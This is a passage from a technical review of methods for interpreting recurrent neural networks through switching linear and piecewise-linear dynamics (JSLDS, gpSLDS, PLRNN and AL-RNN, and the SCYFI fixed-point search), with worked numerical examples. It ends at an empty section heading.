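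The JSLDS had the same eigenvalues and eigenvectors at every step of every trial, so it used one linear system for the whole dataset and never switched. As a check, Smith and colleagues applied jPCA, a method that finds rotations in neural activity, to the GRU's states. The top four planes of rotation it found matched four of the JSLDS's top five, and the frequencies agreed closely. They gave no relative error for this experiment, but the JSLDS and GRU generators stayed close together in sample trials.

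Attribution is most convenient when one matrix applies at every step, because each feature of the starting state then affects each later step through a fixed power of that matrix, as in an ordinary linear recurrence.

### Does the JSLDS explain the network or change it?

In the memory task, co-training gave the GRU a different solution. An ordinary GRU, like the network that Sussillo and Barak studied, had stable fixed points for the eight memories and saddles between them. The co-trained GRU had eight marginally stable points, where a displacement along some directions neither grows nor shrinks much. Typically two or three eigenvalues lay within 0.025 of 1. A looser threshold in the fixed-point search found more points between the eight, but these were also marginally stable rather than saddles.

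Smith and colleagues also started co-training from the weights of a GRU that had already learned the task. Co-training replaced its stable points and saddles with the same marginally stable solution. The JSLDS closely fits the resulting GRU, whose dynamics differ from those of the original.

Both networks do the task, but their solutions behave differently. After 24 steps, a displacement along a direction with eigenvalue 0.975 still has 54% of its size, while one along a direction with eigenvalue 0.5 has less than a millionth. In the ordinary GRU, a slightly stronger pulse at the start of a trial therefore has almost no effect on the state at the end, because the state returns to the stable point. In the co-trained GRU, part of the difference can survive. Path attributions from the JSLDS would describe the co-trained network and could be wrong about the ordinary GRU.

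The marginally stable points are also close to the case the Hartman–Grobman theorem excludes. Smith and colleagues suggest that pushing the network towards solutions that linearize well could reduce this problem in practice.

On the other two tasks, co-training changed much less. An ordinary tanh network found basically the same solution to the integration task, with an eigenvalue of 1 for each cue, though its other eigenvalues tended to have larger imaginary parts. An ordinary LFADS model also had a single fixed point and one linear system. In these cases the JSLDS is probably a fair description of what a network learns without co-training. But Smith and colleagues could tell only because they also trained ordinary networks and analyzed them by the standard method. The JSLDS has the advantage of not needing a separate search for fixed points, but anyone who wants to explain an existing network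 has to do that search anyway as a check.

Smith and colleagues suggest that the change in the memory task may be a benefit. In their view, the JSLDS acts as a regularizer, steering the network towards solutions that a switching linear system describes well, which might make the network more robust or help it generalize. They say testing this would take larger and more detailed studies.

They also propose the JSLDS as a probe, because it should break down only if switching between linearizations around fixed points describes a network's dynamics poorly. A breakdown would be informative, but a good fit is weaker evidence, because training can reshape the network until the JSLDS fits. A good fit shows that a few linear systems can solve the task, but an ordinary network may solve it differently, as the GRU did on the memory task.

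Freezing θ and training only the expansion network would avoid this problem, since any remaining error would then be in approximating the original network. Smith and colleagues suggest setting λ_JSLDS to zero to get a recurrent network that is easier to interpret, or λ_RNN to zero to get only an SLDS, but both variants still change θ. As it stands, the JSLDS is mainly useful to someone who can choose how to train the network. The same is true of minGRU, but the JSLDS keeps the full nonlinear update.

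### Later switching models

Most later work on switching models deals with neural recordings, and much of it tries to repair the recurrent SLDS. Hu, Zoltowski and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Latent Neural Dynamics with Gaussian Process Switching Linear Dynamical Systems*, point out that a recurrent SLDS can flip back and forth between regimes when the state is near a boundary, which produces oscillations that the real system does not have. Their model, the gpSLDS, works in continuous time and blends the linear systems smoothly. The velocity of the state is

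```
f(h) = Σ_j π_j(h) (A_j h + b_j)
```

where the weights π_j(h) are positive and add up to 1. Deep inside a region one weight is close to 1, and near a boundary several linear systems contribute. A parameter τ sets how gradual the change is, and as τ approaches zero the hard switches return. The model also gives a probability distribution over f instead of a single estimate, so a researcher can tell where in the state space the data say little about the dynamics. Hu and colleagues report that it compared favorably with the recurrent SLDS on synthetic data and on recordings from two neuroscience experiments.

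Smooth blending complicates attribution because the derivative of f contains both the blended matrix Σ_j π_j(h) A_j and terms for how the weights change with the state, which are large near the boundaries. Holding the weights at their recorded values discards those terms, as freezing the gates does in a GRU. External inputs enter the gpSLDS through one fixed matrix, so an input's immediate effect on the state is the same in every state. The JSLDS has an input Jacobian at each expansion point, so a pulse could have an effect in one memory state and none in another.

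Mudrik, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS)*, object to having only one regime active at a time. If a brain contains three independent groups of neurons and each group has four modes of activity, an SLDS needs 64 regimes to cover the combinations. Their model learns a set of matrices f_m and uses a weighted mix of a few of them at each step:

```
h_t = (Σ_m c_mt f_m) h_{t-1}
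```

Most of the weights c_mt are zero. Twelve matrices are then enough for the three groups, and the weights can change gradually where an SLDS would have to jump. Mudrik and colleagues applied the model to whole-brain recordings of the worm *C. elegans* and found a variety of dynamics that sorting the activity into discrete states had obscured. Unrolling the recurrence gives a sum over sequences of matrices, which shows which mode carried an influence at each step. However, the weights are fitted to the observed trajectory, so a different trajectory needs a new fit. *LINOCS* (2024) aims to fit linear, switched and decomposed systems better by looking ahead in time during fitting.

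The ∇-SLDS, from *Self-supervised contrastive learning performs non-linear system identification* (2024), chooses the regime at each step by using whichever of its K matrices best predicts the data. This is justified by the same first-order expansion as the JSLDS, taken around K reference points. More reference points give a finer approximation but leave less data for estimating each matrix. The survey *Machine Learning Methods for Studying Latent Neural Activity Dynamics* (2026) lists as an advantage that the method avoids the computation required by a generative recurrent network. But choosing a matrix by how well it predicts the next state requires knowing that state, whereas the expansion network of the JSLDS needs only the previous one.

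Zhang and Saxena, in *Inference of Neural Dynamics Using Switching Recurrent Neural Networks*, argue that linear regimes may be too simple for neural activity and replace each one with a recurrent network. The model's activity can then no longer be written as a sum over paths, because each regime is as hard to unroll as the networks discussed so far.

*Convergent neural dynamical systems for task control* studies recurrent networks that were already trained and leaves their weights unchanged, so the objection to co-training does not apply. It fits a linear state-space model, with one matrix for the recurrence and one for the inputs, to the hidden states along whole trajectories. It uses this model instead of the fixed-point method because fixed points are hard to find in networks driven by changing inputs, and because the same model can be fitted to brain recordings for comparison. However,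 the matrices come from regression on the states rather than from derivatives of F, so they can predict the states well without giving the network's response to a change in one input, particularly if that change would take the state outside the range covered by the data.

Some networks are already switching linear systems, so they need neither an expansion network nor a fit. *Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* (2026) rewrites the almost-linear recurrent network (AL-RNN), in which only P of the M units have a ReLU, as a switching affine system with 2^P regions. The set of active ReLU units determines the region at each step, so the affine map for that step is exact.

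## What can be computed exactly in a recurrent network made of linear pieces?

The trick that turns an AL-RNN into a switching affine system works for every recurrent network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU. Most of the theory concerns the PLRNN, which Durstewitz (2016), in *A State Space Approach for Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, proposed as a model of brain recordings. Papers on it write z_t for the state (not for a gate, as in the GRU), s_t for the input and h for a constant vector:

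```
z_t = A z_{t-1} + W ReLU(z_{t-1}) + h + C s_t
```

The diagonal matrix A sets how much of its own value each unit keeps. W holds the connections between units and has zeros on its diagonal, and C weights the inputs.

### One affine map for each on/off pattern

Once we know which units are positive, the ReLU is just a matrix. Let D be the diagonal matrix with a 1 for each positive unit and a 0 for every other unit. Then ReLU(z) = D z, with no approximation, and the update becomes

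```
z_t = F_D z_{t-1} + h + C s_t,    F_D = A + W D
```

A network with M units has 2^M on/off patterns. Each pattern defines one linear region of the state space, in which the network follows a single affine map.

Take two units that each keep half of their value. Unit 1 excites unit 2 with weight 1, and unit 2 inhibits unit 1 with weight −0.25. The four matrices are

```
both on          only 1 on        only 2 on        both off
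[0.5  -0.25]     [0.5  0  ]       [0.5  -0.25]     [0.5  0  ]
[1     0.5 ]     [1    0.5]       [0     0.5 ]     [0    0.5]
```

Switching a unit off deletes its column of W. The unit then has no effect on the other units, but it still carries half of its own value into the next step. At the boundary between two regions, the unit that switches is exactly zero, so its column contributes nothing either way and the two maps agree. An ordinary SLDS doesn't guarantee this, so its state can jump when the regime changes.

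The input appears only in the offset, so its immediate effect on the state is C s_t in every region. The input can change the matrix only from the next step onwards. A PLRNN therefore can't suppress a repeated pulse when it arrives, as the JSLDS did in the three-bit memory task, and has to cancel the pulse's effect at later steps.

If we record the pattern at each step of a run and write F_t for the matrix that takes z_{t-1} to z_t, the recurrence unrolls into

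```
z_T = F_T ... F_1 z_0 + Σ_t F_T ... F_{t+1} (C s_t + h)
```

Balestriero and Baraniuk (2018) prove a general result in *Mad Max*: a network built from piecewise-linear units such as the ReLU computes an affine function of its input once the input determines which linear piece each unit uses. They include recurrent networks. The tanh and the logistic function are not piecewise linear, so the exact result doesn't extend to GRUs and LSTMs. Holding a ReLU network's activation pattern at its recorded value gives the exact recurrent Jacobian, whereas freezing a GRU's gates does not.

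### Fixed points

Leave out the input for a moment. A fixed point in the region with pattern D satisfies z* = F_D z* + h, so

```
z* = (I − F_D)^(−1) h
```

We then have to check that the signs of z* match the assumed pattern D. If they don't, the solution lies outside the region where its equation holds, and the network has no fixed point in that region. Such solutions are called virtual fixed points. A constant input s replaces h by h + C s. This moves the fixed points, possibly out of their regions, but doesn't change the matrices.

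One unit is enough to show how this works. Let

```
z_t = 1.5 z_{t-1} + 0.5    if z_{t-1} is negative
z_t = 0.5 z_{t-1} + 0.5    if z_{t-1} is positive
```

This is a PLRNN with A = 1.5, W = −1 and h = 0.5, if we allow W a nonzero diagonal entry. The negative side gives 0.5 / (1 − 1.5) = −1, which is negative, so it is a true fixed point. It is unstable because the slope there is 1.5. The positive side gives 0.5 / (1 − 0.5) = 1, which is also a true fixed point, and it is stable because the slope is 0.5. If the constant is −0.5 instead, the negative side gives 1 and the positive side gives −1, so both solutions are virtual and every state goes to minus infinity.

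If I − F_D has no inverse, F_D has an eigenvalue of exactly 1. The region then contains either no fixed point or a line or higher-dimensional set of them. A PLRNN can therefore have an exact line attractor, which the LSTMs and GRUs in the sentiment studies only approximated.

In a PLRNN, the linear model around a fixed point z* is also exact, which is more than the Hartman–Grobman theorem guarantees. As long as the state stays in the same linear region as z*, k steps multiply its displacement from z* by F_D^k, and the boundaries of that region are known.

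### Crossing a boundary

When the one-unit network starts at −0.5, its next four states are −0.25, 0.125, 0.5625 and 0.78125. The first two steps use the slope 1.5 and the last two use 0.5. By step four, a small change in the starting state has therefore been multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5625.

If the network starts at −0.3 instead, the linear model from the first run predicts 0.78125 + 0.5625 × 0.2 = 0.89375 at step four. The true states are 0.05, 0.525, 0.7625 and 0.88125. The prediction is 0.0125 too high because the state is already positive after one step, so the second step has slope 0.5 instead of the 1.5 it had in the first run.

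We can calculate the range of starts for which the first linear model is exact. The state after one step is negative only if the start is below −1/3, and the state after two steps is positive only if the start is above −5/9. Every start between −5/9 and −1/3 therefore follows the same pattern, and the prediction is exact for all of them. Above −1/3, the product of slopes drops from 0.5625 to 0.1875.

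In this example the error in the final state is only about 1.4%, but the sensitivity to the starting state has fallen by a factor of three. This can't be seen from the first run alone, so one has to check separately how close each state came to a boundary.

### Cycles

Many networks never settle at a point but repeat a sequence of states. A state z in a cycle of length 2 that visits regions with matrices F_1 and F_2 satisfies z = F_2 (F_1 z + h) + h, which gives

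```
z = (I − F_2 F_1)^(−1) (I + F_2) h
```

The same method works for longer cycles. Each state in the cycle must pass the sign check for its own region, and the eigenvalues of the product F_k ... F_1 determine whether nearby states approach the cycle or move away from it.

For example, let the slope be 0.5 for negative states and −1.2 for positive ones, with h = 1. The formula gives the states 0.9375 and −0.125, which alternate in sign, and the product of the slopes is −0.6, so the cycle is stable. A single linear map cannot have an isolated cycle, so the states of such a cycle always lie in at least two regions.

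No comparable formula exists for a GRU. Sussillo and Barak's fixed-point search could be used to look for cycles by minimizing the distance between a state and the state k steps later, but the results would be approximate, and someone would have to choose a threshold for accepting them.

### Searching the regions

Each of these calculations solves a small linear system, but there are very many of them. Durstewitz thought that checking every region for a fixed point was feasible up to about 30 units, which means a billion regions. Finding cycles requires more calculations, because each state in a cycle can be in any region. For a cycle of length k in a network of M units, there are about 2^(Mk) combinations, or 10^15 for cycles of length 5 in a 10-unit network.

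Eisenmann, Monfared and colleagues (2023), in *Bifurcations and loss jumps in RNN training*, avoid this with an algorithm called SCYFI. It picks a random pattern, solves for the fixed point or cycle, and checks whether the signs of the solution match the pattern. If they don't, SCYFI uses those signs as the next pattern and solves again. After a set number of failures, it starts over from a new random pattern.

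In the two-unit network above, with h = (1, −1), the search takes three guesses. Guessing that both units are off gives the solution (2, −2), but unit 1 is positive, so the guess is wrong. Guessing that only unit 1 is on gives (2, 2), but unit 2 is also positive, so this is wrong too. Guessing that both are on gives (1.5, 1), which is a fixed point because both units are positive. The eigenvalues there are 0.5 ± 0.5i, with absolute value 0.71, so nearby states spiral into the fixed point.

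In two-unit networks, the number of combinations SCYFI tried before finding a cycle grew only linearly with the cycle's length. Larger networks are harder to test because nobody knows the right answer in advance, so Eisenmann and colleagues built networks around a fixed point they had chosen. The effort to find it grew polynomially or more slowly with the number of units, for eigenvalues they regard as reasonable. They can prove fast convergence only under special conditions on the weights. Earlier, *Tractable Dendritic RNNs for Reconstructing Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (Brenner, Hess and colleagues, 2022) reported finding all fixed points of a trained PLRNN in under a second and cycles of up to 40 states within 20 seconds, on one processor.

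The fixed points and cycles that SCYFI returns are exact, up to rounding, but it may miss some. With enough random restarts it will almost surely find them all, though no one can say how many restarts a given large network needs. The numerical search for fixed points has the same weakness.

### Borders between outcomes

In the one-unit network, every start above −1 converges to 1 and every start below −1 goes to minus infinity, so the unstable fixed point at −1 is the border. With more units, the border is often a surface made up of all the states that converge to a saddle, called the saddle's stable manifold.

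*Detecting Invariant Manifolds in ReLU-Based RNNs* (Eisenmann, Brändle and colleagues, 2025) computes a saddle's stable manifold piece by piece. The SCYFI algorithm first finds the saddle. Inside the saddle's own region, the manifold is flat and spanned by the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues have absolute value below 1. The method then picks points on this flat piece and runs the network backwards until they land in neighbouring regions. It fits the next piece, flat or curved, through those points and repeats the procedure until it finds no new regions.

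Running a network backwards requires that each state has only one predecessor. This holds if the determinants of the matrices F_D have the same sign in neighbouring regions. The two-unit example meets this condition, with determinants of 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.25, but the one-unit network with slopes 0.5 and −1.2 does not. Eisenmann and colleagues penalise negative determinants during training, and find that applying the penalty to 1% of the regions makes almost the whole network invertible.

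Their most useful examples measure how far an attractor lies from the border. A 15-unit network with six ReLUs, trained on a two-choice task, had a stable state for each choice. These states lay 0.34 and 0.32 from the border between them, so neither choice had a built-in advantage. A 25-unit network trained on the voltage of a cortical neuron had a stable resting state and a cycle of 38 states that corresponds to spiking. The resting state lay 1.2 from the border and the cycle stayed at least 2.3 from it, so starting the spiking would take a smaller push than stopping it.

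A sum of paths for one trajectory measures how much each input moved the state, but not how much more it would have taken to change the outcome, which can be computed from the border. However, in chaotic networks the surfaces can fold into fractals, which flat and curved pieces cannot capture. In the worst case the algorithm has to visit every region, and it misses any border whose saddle SCYFI did not find.

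### What the variants gain and keep

Durstewitz's original model is statistical. It adds random noise to each update, treats the state as hidden, and models the recordings as a noisy linear function of the ReLU outputs. He fitted it by expectation-maximization, which alternates between estimating the states from the weights and the weights from the states. To estimate the states, the algorithm needs to know which units are on at every step. It guesses the full on/off pattern, solves one large linear system, and flips the entries that the solution contradicts. Durstewitz describes this as a Newton-type iteration, and SCYFI later used the same procedure.

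He applied the model to 19 neurons in rats performing a memory task, and five units were enough to capture the main dynamics. The fitted networks rarely had several stable states. Most relied on slow dynamics close to a bifurcation, a point where a small change in the weights qualitatively changes the network's behavior.

The dendritic PLRNN of Brenner and colleagues replaces each ReLU with a weighted sum of B ReLUs that have different thresholds. Each unit then has up to B + 1 linear pieces instead of two, so fewer units can produce the same dynamics. Brenner and colleagues prove that any such network with M units can be rewritten as an ordinary PLRNN with M × B units, so its fixed points and cycles can still be computed exactly. They also give a version whose states stay bounded if A shrinks every vector.

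Across six benchmarks, the dendritic PLRNN was best or close to best at reproducing the long-run shape of the dynamics. On recordings of human brain waves, the mismatch between real and simulated trajectories was 1.96, against 8.3 for the next-best method. SINDy did better on the Lorenz-63 system, a three-variable model of atmospheric convection (0.04 against 0.13), because it searches among polynomials and the Lorenz equations are polynomials. The dendritic PLRNN's smaller state makes a path attribution shorter to write down, but each unit has more boundaries that a changed input could push it across.

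Brändle, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Continuous-Time Piecewise-Linear Recurrent Neural Networks*, turn the update into a differential equation, dz/dt = F_D z + h. Inside a region its solution is a sum of exponentials plus a constant, so a computer can evaluate the state at any moment without stepping through the time in between. No formula gives the moment at which the trajectory leaves the region, so the algorithm has to search for the first time at which some unit crosses zero. Fixed points can still be computed exactly, as −F_D^(−1) h. Finding a cycle through r regions requires solving M − 1 + r equations for the crossing times and one starting state, with a good first guess about the order in which it visits the regions.

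With the continuous-time network, observations no longer have to arrive at equal intervals. When Brändle and colleagues trained on a simulated spiking neuron and kept only a random 10% of the observations, the mismatch was 6.6 for the continuous-time network and 15.3 for the ordinary PLRNN. With regular sampling the two were about equal. Neural ODEs, which learn a general differential equation and integrate it numerically, did about as well on the irregular data (6.2 for the best of them). On the Lorenz system, however, the most accurate neural ODE took 107 seconds to train, compared with 33 for the continuous-time PLRNN with the same number of ReLUs and 5 for the ordinary PLRNN. Durstewitz is an author of all the PLRNN papers named here, so his own group made all these comparisons.

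### Teacher forcing

Changing the weights of a PLRNN moves its fixed points and sometimes destroys them. In the one-unit network, as the slope on the positive side rises from 0.5 towards 1, the stable fixed point 0.5 / (1 − slope) moves from 1 to 5 at a slope of 0.9 and to 50 at 0.99. Beyond 1 it no longer exists. The training gradient grows even faster. Eisenmann and colleagues (2023) prove that in a PLRNN of any size the gradient tends to infinity at a bifurcation where a fixed point disappears in this way. When they trained a network on a neuron's voltage, the loss jumped at such a bifurcation, and the network's states, which had closely followed the real spikes, diverged to minus infinity.

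Chaotic data add to the difficulty because small differences between trajectories grow exponentially, and the product F_T ... F_1 and the gradient grow with them.

Teacher forcing reduces both problems. In Brenner and colleagues' version, the first N units of the state represent the N observed quantities. During training, the algorithm lets the network run freely for a set number of steps, overwrites those N units with the observed values, then repeats. An overwritten unit keeps nothing from earlier steps, so errors and gradients have less time to build up. After training, the network runs without any correction.

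A gentler version mixes a share 1 − α of the network's own state with a share α from the data, which multiplies each step's matrix by 1 − α. Eisenmann and colleagues prove that if the norms of A and W add up to r, and r is above 1, then any α between 1 − 1/r and 1 keeps the fixed point from diverging to infinity during training. For r = 1.25, an α above 0.2 is enough.

*Teacher Forcing as Generalized Bayes* examines what this procedure optimizes. The training loss measures how well the network predicts while it is repeatedly corrected, which differs from how probable the data are under the free-running network. To compare the two, the study added noise to AL-RNNs trained on the Lorenz system, so that several sequences of regions could explain the same data. Teacher forcing follows only one of these sequences, so its loss appeared to constrain the weights much more tightly than the data do.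 Summed over all directions in weight space, the curvature of the loss was 10 to 1,000 times too high, although it was not too high in most individual directions. Error bars for the weights would tend to be too narrow if they were computed from this curvature.

The study took 12 networks trained with teacher forcing and trained them further to increase the probability of the data. The probability of held-out data rose, but the simulated trajectories matched the Lorenz system less well. The largest Lyapunov exponent, the average rate at which nearby trajectories separate, fell from close to the true value to far below it. This exponent is the long-run growth rate of the product F_T ... F_1, so the networks became less accurate in how strongly early states influence later ones. The result covers only one chaotic system and probabilities computed over short windows of data.

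### Which network do the exact results describe?

A PLRNN trained to do a task, such as the two-choice task, is itself the network to explain, so all the exact results apply to it directly. Most PLRNNs, however, are trained to imitate recordings or simulations of something else, and Brändle and colleagues call such a network a surrogate model. A PLRNN fitted to the states of a trained GRU would also be a surrogate. Its regions, fixed points and matrices would be exact for the PLRNN, but not necessarily for the GRU.

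These surrogates can closely match the original system. Networks trained only on trajectories from the Lorenz attractor had fixed points close to those of the true equations, although the training data never showed a state at rest. The stable and unstable manifolds that Eisenmann and colleagues computed from their network also agreed well with those of the original equations. This check isn't possible when the true equations are unknown. Eisenmann and colleagues fitted a network to a human electrocardiogram and found an intersection of manifolds, which implies that the network is chaotic. They took this to confirm chaos in the signal as well, which it doesn't strictly establish. The resting state beside the spiking cycle has somewhat better support, because Brändle and colleagues also found one in recordings of cortical neurons using a continuous-time network.

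Durstewitz pointed out a further problem in his first paper. If the observations are a linear function of the hidden states, one can transform the states by any invertible matrix, undo the transformation in the readout, and predict the same data, although the ReLUs restrict this freedom somewhat. He thought this might not matter much to someone interested in the dynamics. But it matters for path attribution, because two equally good fits can divide an influence among different units.

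When a PLRNN is fitted to a GRU, comparing their Jacobians is a stricter check than comparing their states. One can compute the GRU's recurrent Jacobian at every state and compare it with the matrix F_D that the fitted PLRNN uses at the same step.

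## How many linear pieces does a task need?

Every linear region of a PLRNN has an exact affine map, but each extra ReLU can double the number of regions. A network with 20 ReLUs can have about a million regions, and one with 100 can have about 10^30, far too many for anyone to read. Path attribution is also more likely to carry over between runs when a network has few regions, because a sum of paths recorded on one run holds for another only if both pass through the same regions in the same order.

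Shrinking the state is rarely an option. Brenner, Hemmer and colleagues (2024), in *Almost-Linear RNNs Yield Highly Interpretable Symbolic Codes in Dynamical Systems Reconstruction*, note that a PLRNN often needs at least about as many units as there are observed quantities. Their AL-RNN therefore keeps all M units but applies the ReLU only to the last P:

```
z_t = A z_{t-1} + W Φ(z_{t-1}) + h
Φ(z) = (z_1, ..., z_{M-P}, ReLU(z_{M-P+1}), ..., ReLU(z_M))
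```

Only the P units with a ReLU can switch, so there are 2^P linear regions. With M = 20 units and P = 2, there are four regions, compared with about a million if every unit had a ReLU. At P = 0 the network is an ordinary linear recurrence, and at P = M it is a PLRNN.

In a comparison by Brenner and colleagues, the AL-RNN did at least as well as most other methods on simulated chaotic systems and on heart and brain recordings. A few ReLUs brought most of the improvement, after which performance levelled off. Extra linear units could not make up for missing ReLUs.

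### Regions as symbols

Each region gets a symbol, for example a binary code with a 1 for every ReLU that is on, so a run of the network becomes a string of symbols. The one-unit network of the previous section, with slope 1.5 for negative states and 0.5 for positive ones, produces the string 0, 0, 1, 1 over four steps when it starts at −0.5, and 0, 1, 1, 1 when it starts at −0.3. The string determines the product of the slopes, which is why the two runs differ in their sensitivity to the starting state.

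A transition graph summarizes many such strings. It has one node per symbol and an arrow from one node to another if the network moves from the first region to the second in a single step. In the example, arrows lead from 0 to 0, from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 1. No arrow leads from 1 back to 0, so a positive state stays positive.

Brenner and colleagues prove that the strings preserve the network's long-run behavior if its states stay bounded and no region's matrix has an eigenvalue of absolute value 1. A trajectory converges to a fixed point exactly when its string ends in one symbol repeated forever. Once the symbol stops changing, a single affine map applies, and a bounded trajectory of such a map can only converge to its fixed point. A trajectory converges to a cycle exactly when its string ends in a repeating block, and it is aperiodic exactly when its string is.

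Memory tasks come close to the excluded case. A network that stores a running total has an eigenvalue of about 1 and may stay in one region throughout. It would then produce the same string for a positive film review and a negative one, because the string gives only the matrices along the path, and the total is stored in the state's position within the region.

The two standard test systems for the AL-RNN, Rössler and Lorenz-63, are chaotic. A single affine map can't produce chaos, so any piecewise-linear model of the Rössler system needs at least two regions and therefore at least one ReLU. The Lorenz-63 system has three fixed points, one inside each of its two lobes and one between them. Each normally needs its own region, and three regions take at least two ReLUs. Brenner and colleagues report that AL-RNNs trained only on time series found the known minimal piecewise-linear representations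 of both systems.

### Where a linear recurrence is enough

In *Uncovering the Computational Roles of Nonlinearity in Sequence Modeling Using Almost-Linear RNNs*, Brenner and Koppe (2025) varied P on tasks more typical of recurrent networks than reproducing a chaotic system. Their networks had a single layer of at most 128 units and a linear readout, and a training penalty encouraged half of the units to hold their values for a long time.

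A linear recurrence was enough to classify IMDB reviews by sentiment. Its accuracy did not differ significantly from that of a network with 100 ReLUs (p = 0.20). One slow mode, with an eigenvalue near 1, accounted for 98% of the variance of the state, much like the line attractor that Maheswaranathan and colleagues found in LSTMs and GRUs. But pretrained word vectors and a small nonlinear network did part of the task before the words reached the recurrence, so the result concerns only how the evidence adds up over time.

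In two further tasks, recognizing handwritten digits pixel by pixel and recognizing spoken commands, the networks again relied on slow modes, and a few ReLUs gave a modest but significant gain. On the digits, each class had its own group of neighbouring regions with slightly different eigenvalues, which pushed the final states of the classes apart. Accuracy fell again when every unit had a ReLU.

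### Where one ReLU changes the outcome

In the addition task, each step supplies a random number and a mark, which is 1 at two steps and 0 at the rest. The network must output the sum of the two marked numbers. A linear recurrence can't do this, because each number has the same effect on the final state whether or not it is marked. Brenner and Koppe found that one ReLU lowered the error by orders of magnitude.

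Two units are enough to see why, if the numbers lie between 0 and 1. Let v_t be the number and m_t the mark, and let

```
u_t = v_t + m_t − 1
a_t = a_{t-1} + ReLU(u_{t-1})
```

If the mark is 1, u_t equals v_t and the ReLU passes it to the running total a. If the mark is 0, u_t is at most zero, so the ReLU outputs zero. This network is an AL-RNN with M = 2 and P = 1, and its symbol sequence matches the marks.

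In this example, an input's credit can also differ from the effect of removing it. Suppose a marked number is 0.3. The ReLU is on, so the sum of paths assigns 0.3 to the number, 1 to the mark and −1 to the offset, which correctly adds up to 0.3. Setting the number to zero lowers the total by 0.3, as its credit predicts, but setting the mark to zero lowers it by 0.3 rather than 1, because the ReLU switches off.

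The trained networks learned a different solution. Their state drifted steadily along a line throughout the sequence, and at each marked step the ReLU units moved it onto a parallel line with the right offset. Networks with tanh units instead of ReLUs had about ten times the squared error. A tanh has no sharp boundary, so the network has to approximate one by moving its activity between the nearly straight and the flat parts of the curve.

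In the copy task, the network reads eight symbols, waits 200 steps and then repeats them. A linear recurrence did better than chance but never reached high accuracy. One ReLU often gave perfect recall, and more ReLUs made the results worse. Brenner and Koppe examined one successful network with a single ReLU. It used one linear region to read and repeat the symbols and the other to store them during the wait, when the state moved along a complicated cycle. The sequence of symbols determined where the state entered the cycle, and therefore where it exited.

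A third group of tasks asks for different responses to the same stimulus, depending on a cue. One of these used recordings from rats and required the network to reproduce both the neural activity and the animal's decisions. Linear recurrences stayed at chance, but one ReLU was enough for nearly perfect accuracy. The ReLU separated trials with different rules into different regions, and the response was linear within each region.

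### Sharing regions between tasks

Brenner and Koppe also trained single networks on 11 short cognitive tasks at once. Some tasks came in pairs, with the network responding towards a stimulus in one version and away from it in the other. A linear recurrence can learn either version alone, but it can't reverse its response when the cue changes. Linear networks solved two of the tasks. Adding one ReLU brought large gains on nearly all the tasks, and the same ReLU boundary separated the two versions in several pairs.

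The best number of ReLUs, P, depended on the amount of training data. With 20 examples per task, networks with one to eight ReLUs did much better than both linear and fully nonlinear ones. With 500, the fully nonlinear networks were best, though networks with two to eight ReLUs remained competitive. At P = 4, related tasks used similar sets of regions, whereas at P = 64 each task used its own regions. The number of regions a network uses therefore depends on its size and training data as well as the task.

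The hardest test was SCAN, in which a network translates commands such as "run opposite left after walk right" into a sequence of actions. One AL-RNN of 128 units, the encoder, read the command, and another, the decoder, produced the actions. Together they got 20–30% of sequences entirely correct when both recurrences were linear, above 99.9% with 32 ReLUs each, and about 96% with 128 ReLUs each. Accuracy still reached 99% with a linear encoder if the decoder had 64 ReLUs, but it stayed below 80% with a linear decoder.

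Thirty-two ReLUs allow more than four billion regions. A version with a fully nonlinear reader (128 ReLUs) and only four ReLUs in the second network also gave over 99%, and was easier to interpret. Commands containing "and" started the second network in different regions from commands containing "after". However, the difficult part had moved into the reader.

Counting ReLUs can overstate how nonlinear a network is. In the addition task, fully nonlinear networks often shifted units so far from zero that the units never switched and were linear in practice. The number of linear regions a network visits is a better measure. A copy-task network with ten ReLUs visited only a few of its 1,024 regions, while fully nonlinear networks visited hundreds on the same task.

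### Nonlinearity outside the recurrence

A recurrence needs less nonlinearity if other parts of the model supply it. *Resurrecting Recurrent Neural Networks for Long Sequences* (2023) reports that removing the nonlinearity from the recurrent layers of a deep network improved test accuracy on most tasks of Long Range Arena, a benchmark for long inputs. The network kept the nonlinear layers between its recurrent layers.

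*Universality of Linear Recurrences Followed by Non-linear Projections* (2023) proves that one linear recurrence, followed by an MLP that acts on each position separately, can approximate any sufficiently regular map from finite input sequences to output sequences. In the proof, the recurrence stores the whole input sequence without loss, and the MLP computes the output from it. One can unroll such a recurrence exactly, but its paths would show only that it stores every input. The inputs interact inside the MLP, and path expansion fails at the MLPs in transformers too.

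The same trade-off appears in DynaMix, a model that continues a time series from a system it has not seen before. It combines the predictions of several AL-RNNs, with weights that depend on the current state and on a sample of the series. Hemmer, Plaswig and Durstewitz (2026), in *A Minimal Interpretable Architecture for Zero-Shot Reconstruction of Dynamical Systems*, found that they could make the AL-RNNs fully linear and largely keep the performance, because the comparison with the sample was itself nonlinear. They reduced the model further to

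```
z_{t+1} = α (z_t − c_near) + c_next
```

where c_near is the point in the sample closest to the current state, c_next is the point that followed it, and α is a single number.

This map has a region for every sample point that can be the nearest one, possibly thousands, but it is easy to understand because every region has the same matrix, α times the identity, and only the offset differs. A small change in the state is therefore multiplied by α^k after k steps, whichever regions the state passes through, as long as the change does not alter which points are nearest. The number of regions is a poor measure of complexity when the maps in them are nearly the same.

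### Fixed points set a minimum

For networks whose regions do differ, the number of fixed points sets a lower limit on the number of regions. In *From Redundancy to Minimality*, Tamura and Tanaka (2026) prove that a piecewise-linear model that reproduces Q fixed points, each in a region the model visits, must visit at least Q regions. A region has at most one fixed point if I − F_D is invertible, so no two of these fixed points can share a region. P ReLUs give at most 2^P regions, so P must be at least log2 Q, rounded up. For example, five fixed points need at least five regions and three ReLUs.

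The proof does not cover fixed points on a boundary or regions where I − F_D has no inverse, such as those with a line attractor. A linear recurrence can therefore store a running total in a single region.

The limit can also be too low. The one-unit network with slopes 0.5 and −1.2 and constant 1 has a single fixed point, at about 0.45, so the limit is one region and no ReLU. But the network also has a stable cycle, which needs two regions.

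The number of linear pieces a task needs depends on which fixed points the solution includes. In the three-bit task, the eight memories need at least eight regions and three ReLUs. If the solution also includes the saddles between the memories, it has up to 27 fixed points and needs at least five ReLUs. The GRU that Smith and colleagues trained alongside their JSLDS did the task without the saddles.

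### Removing ReLUs from a trained network

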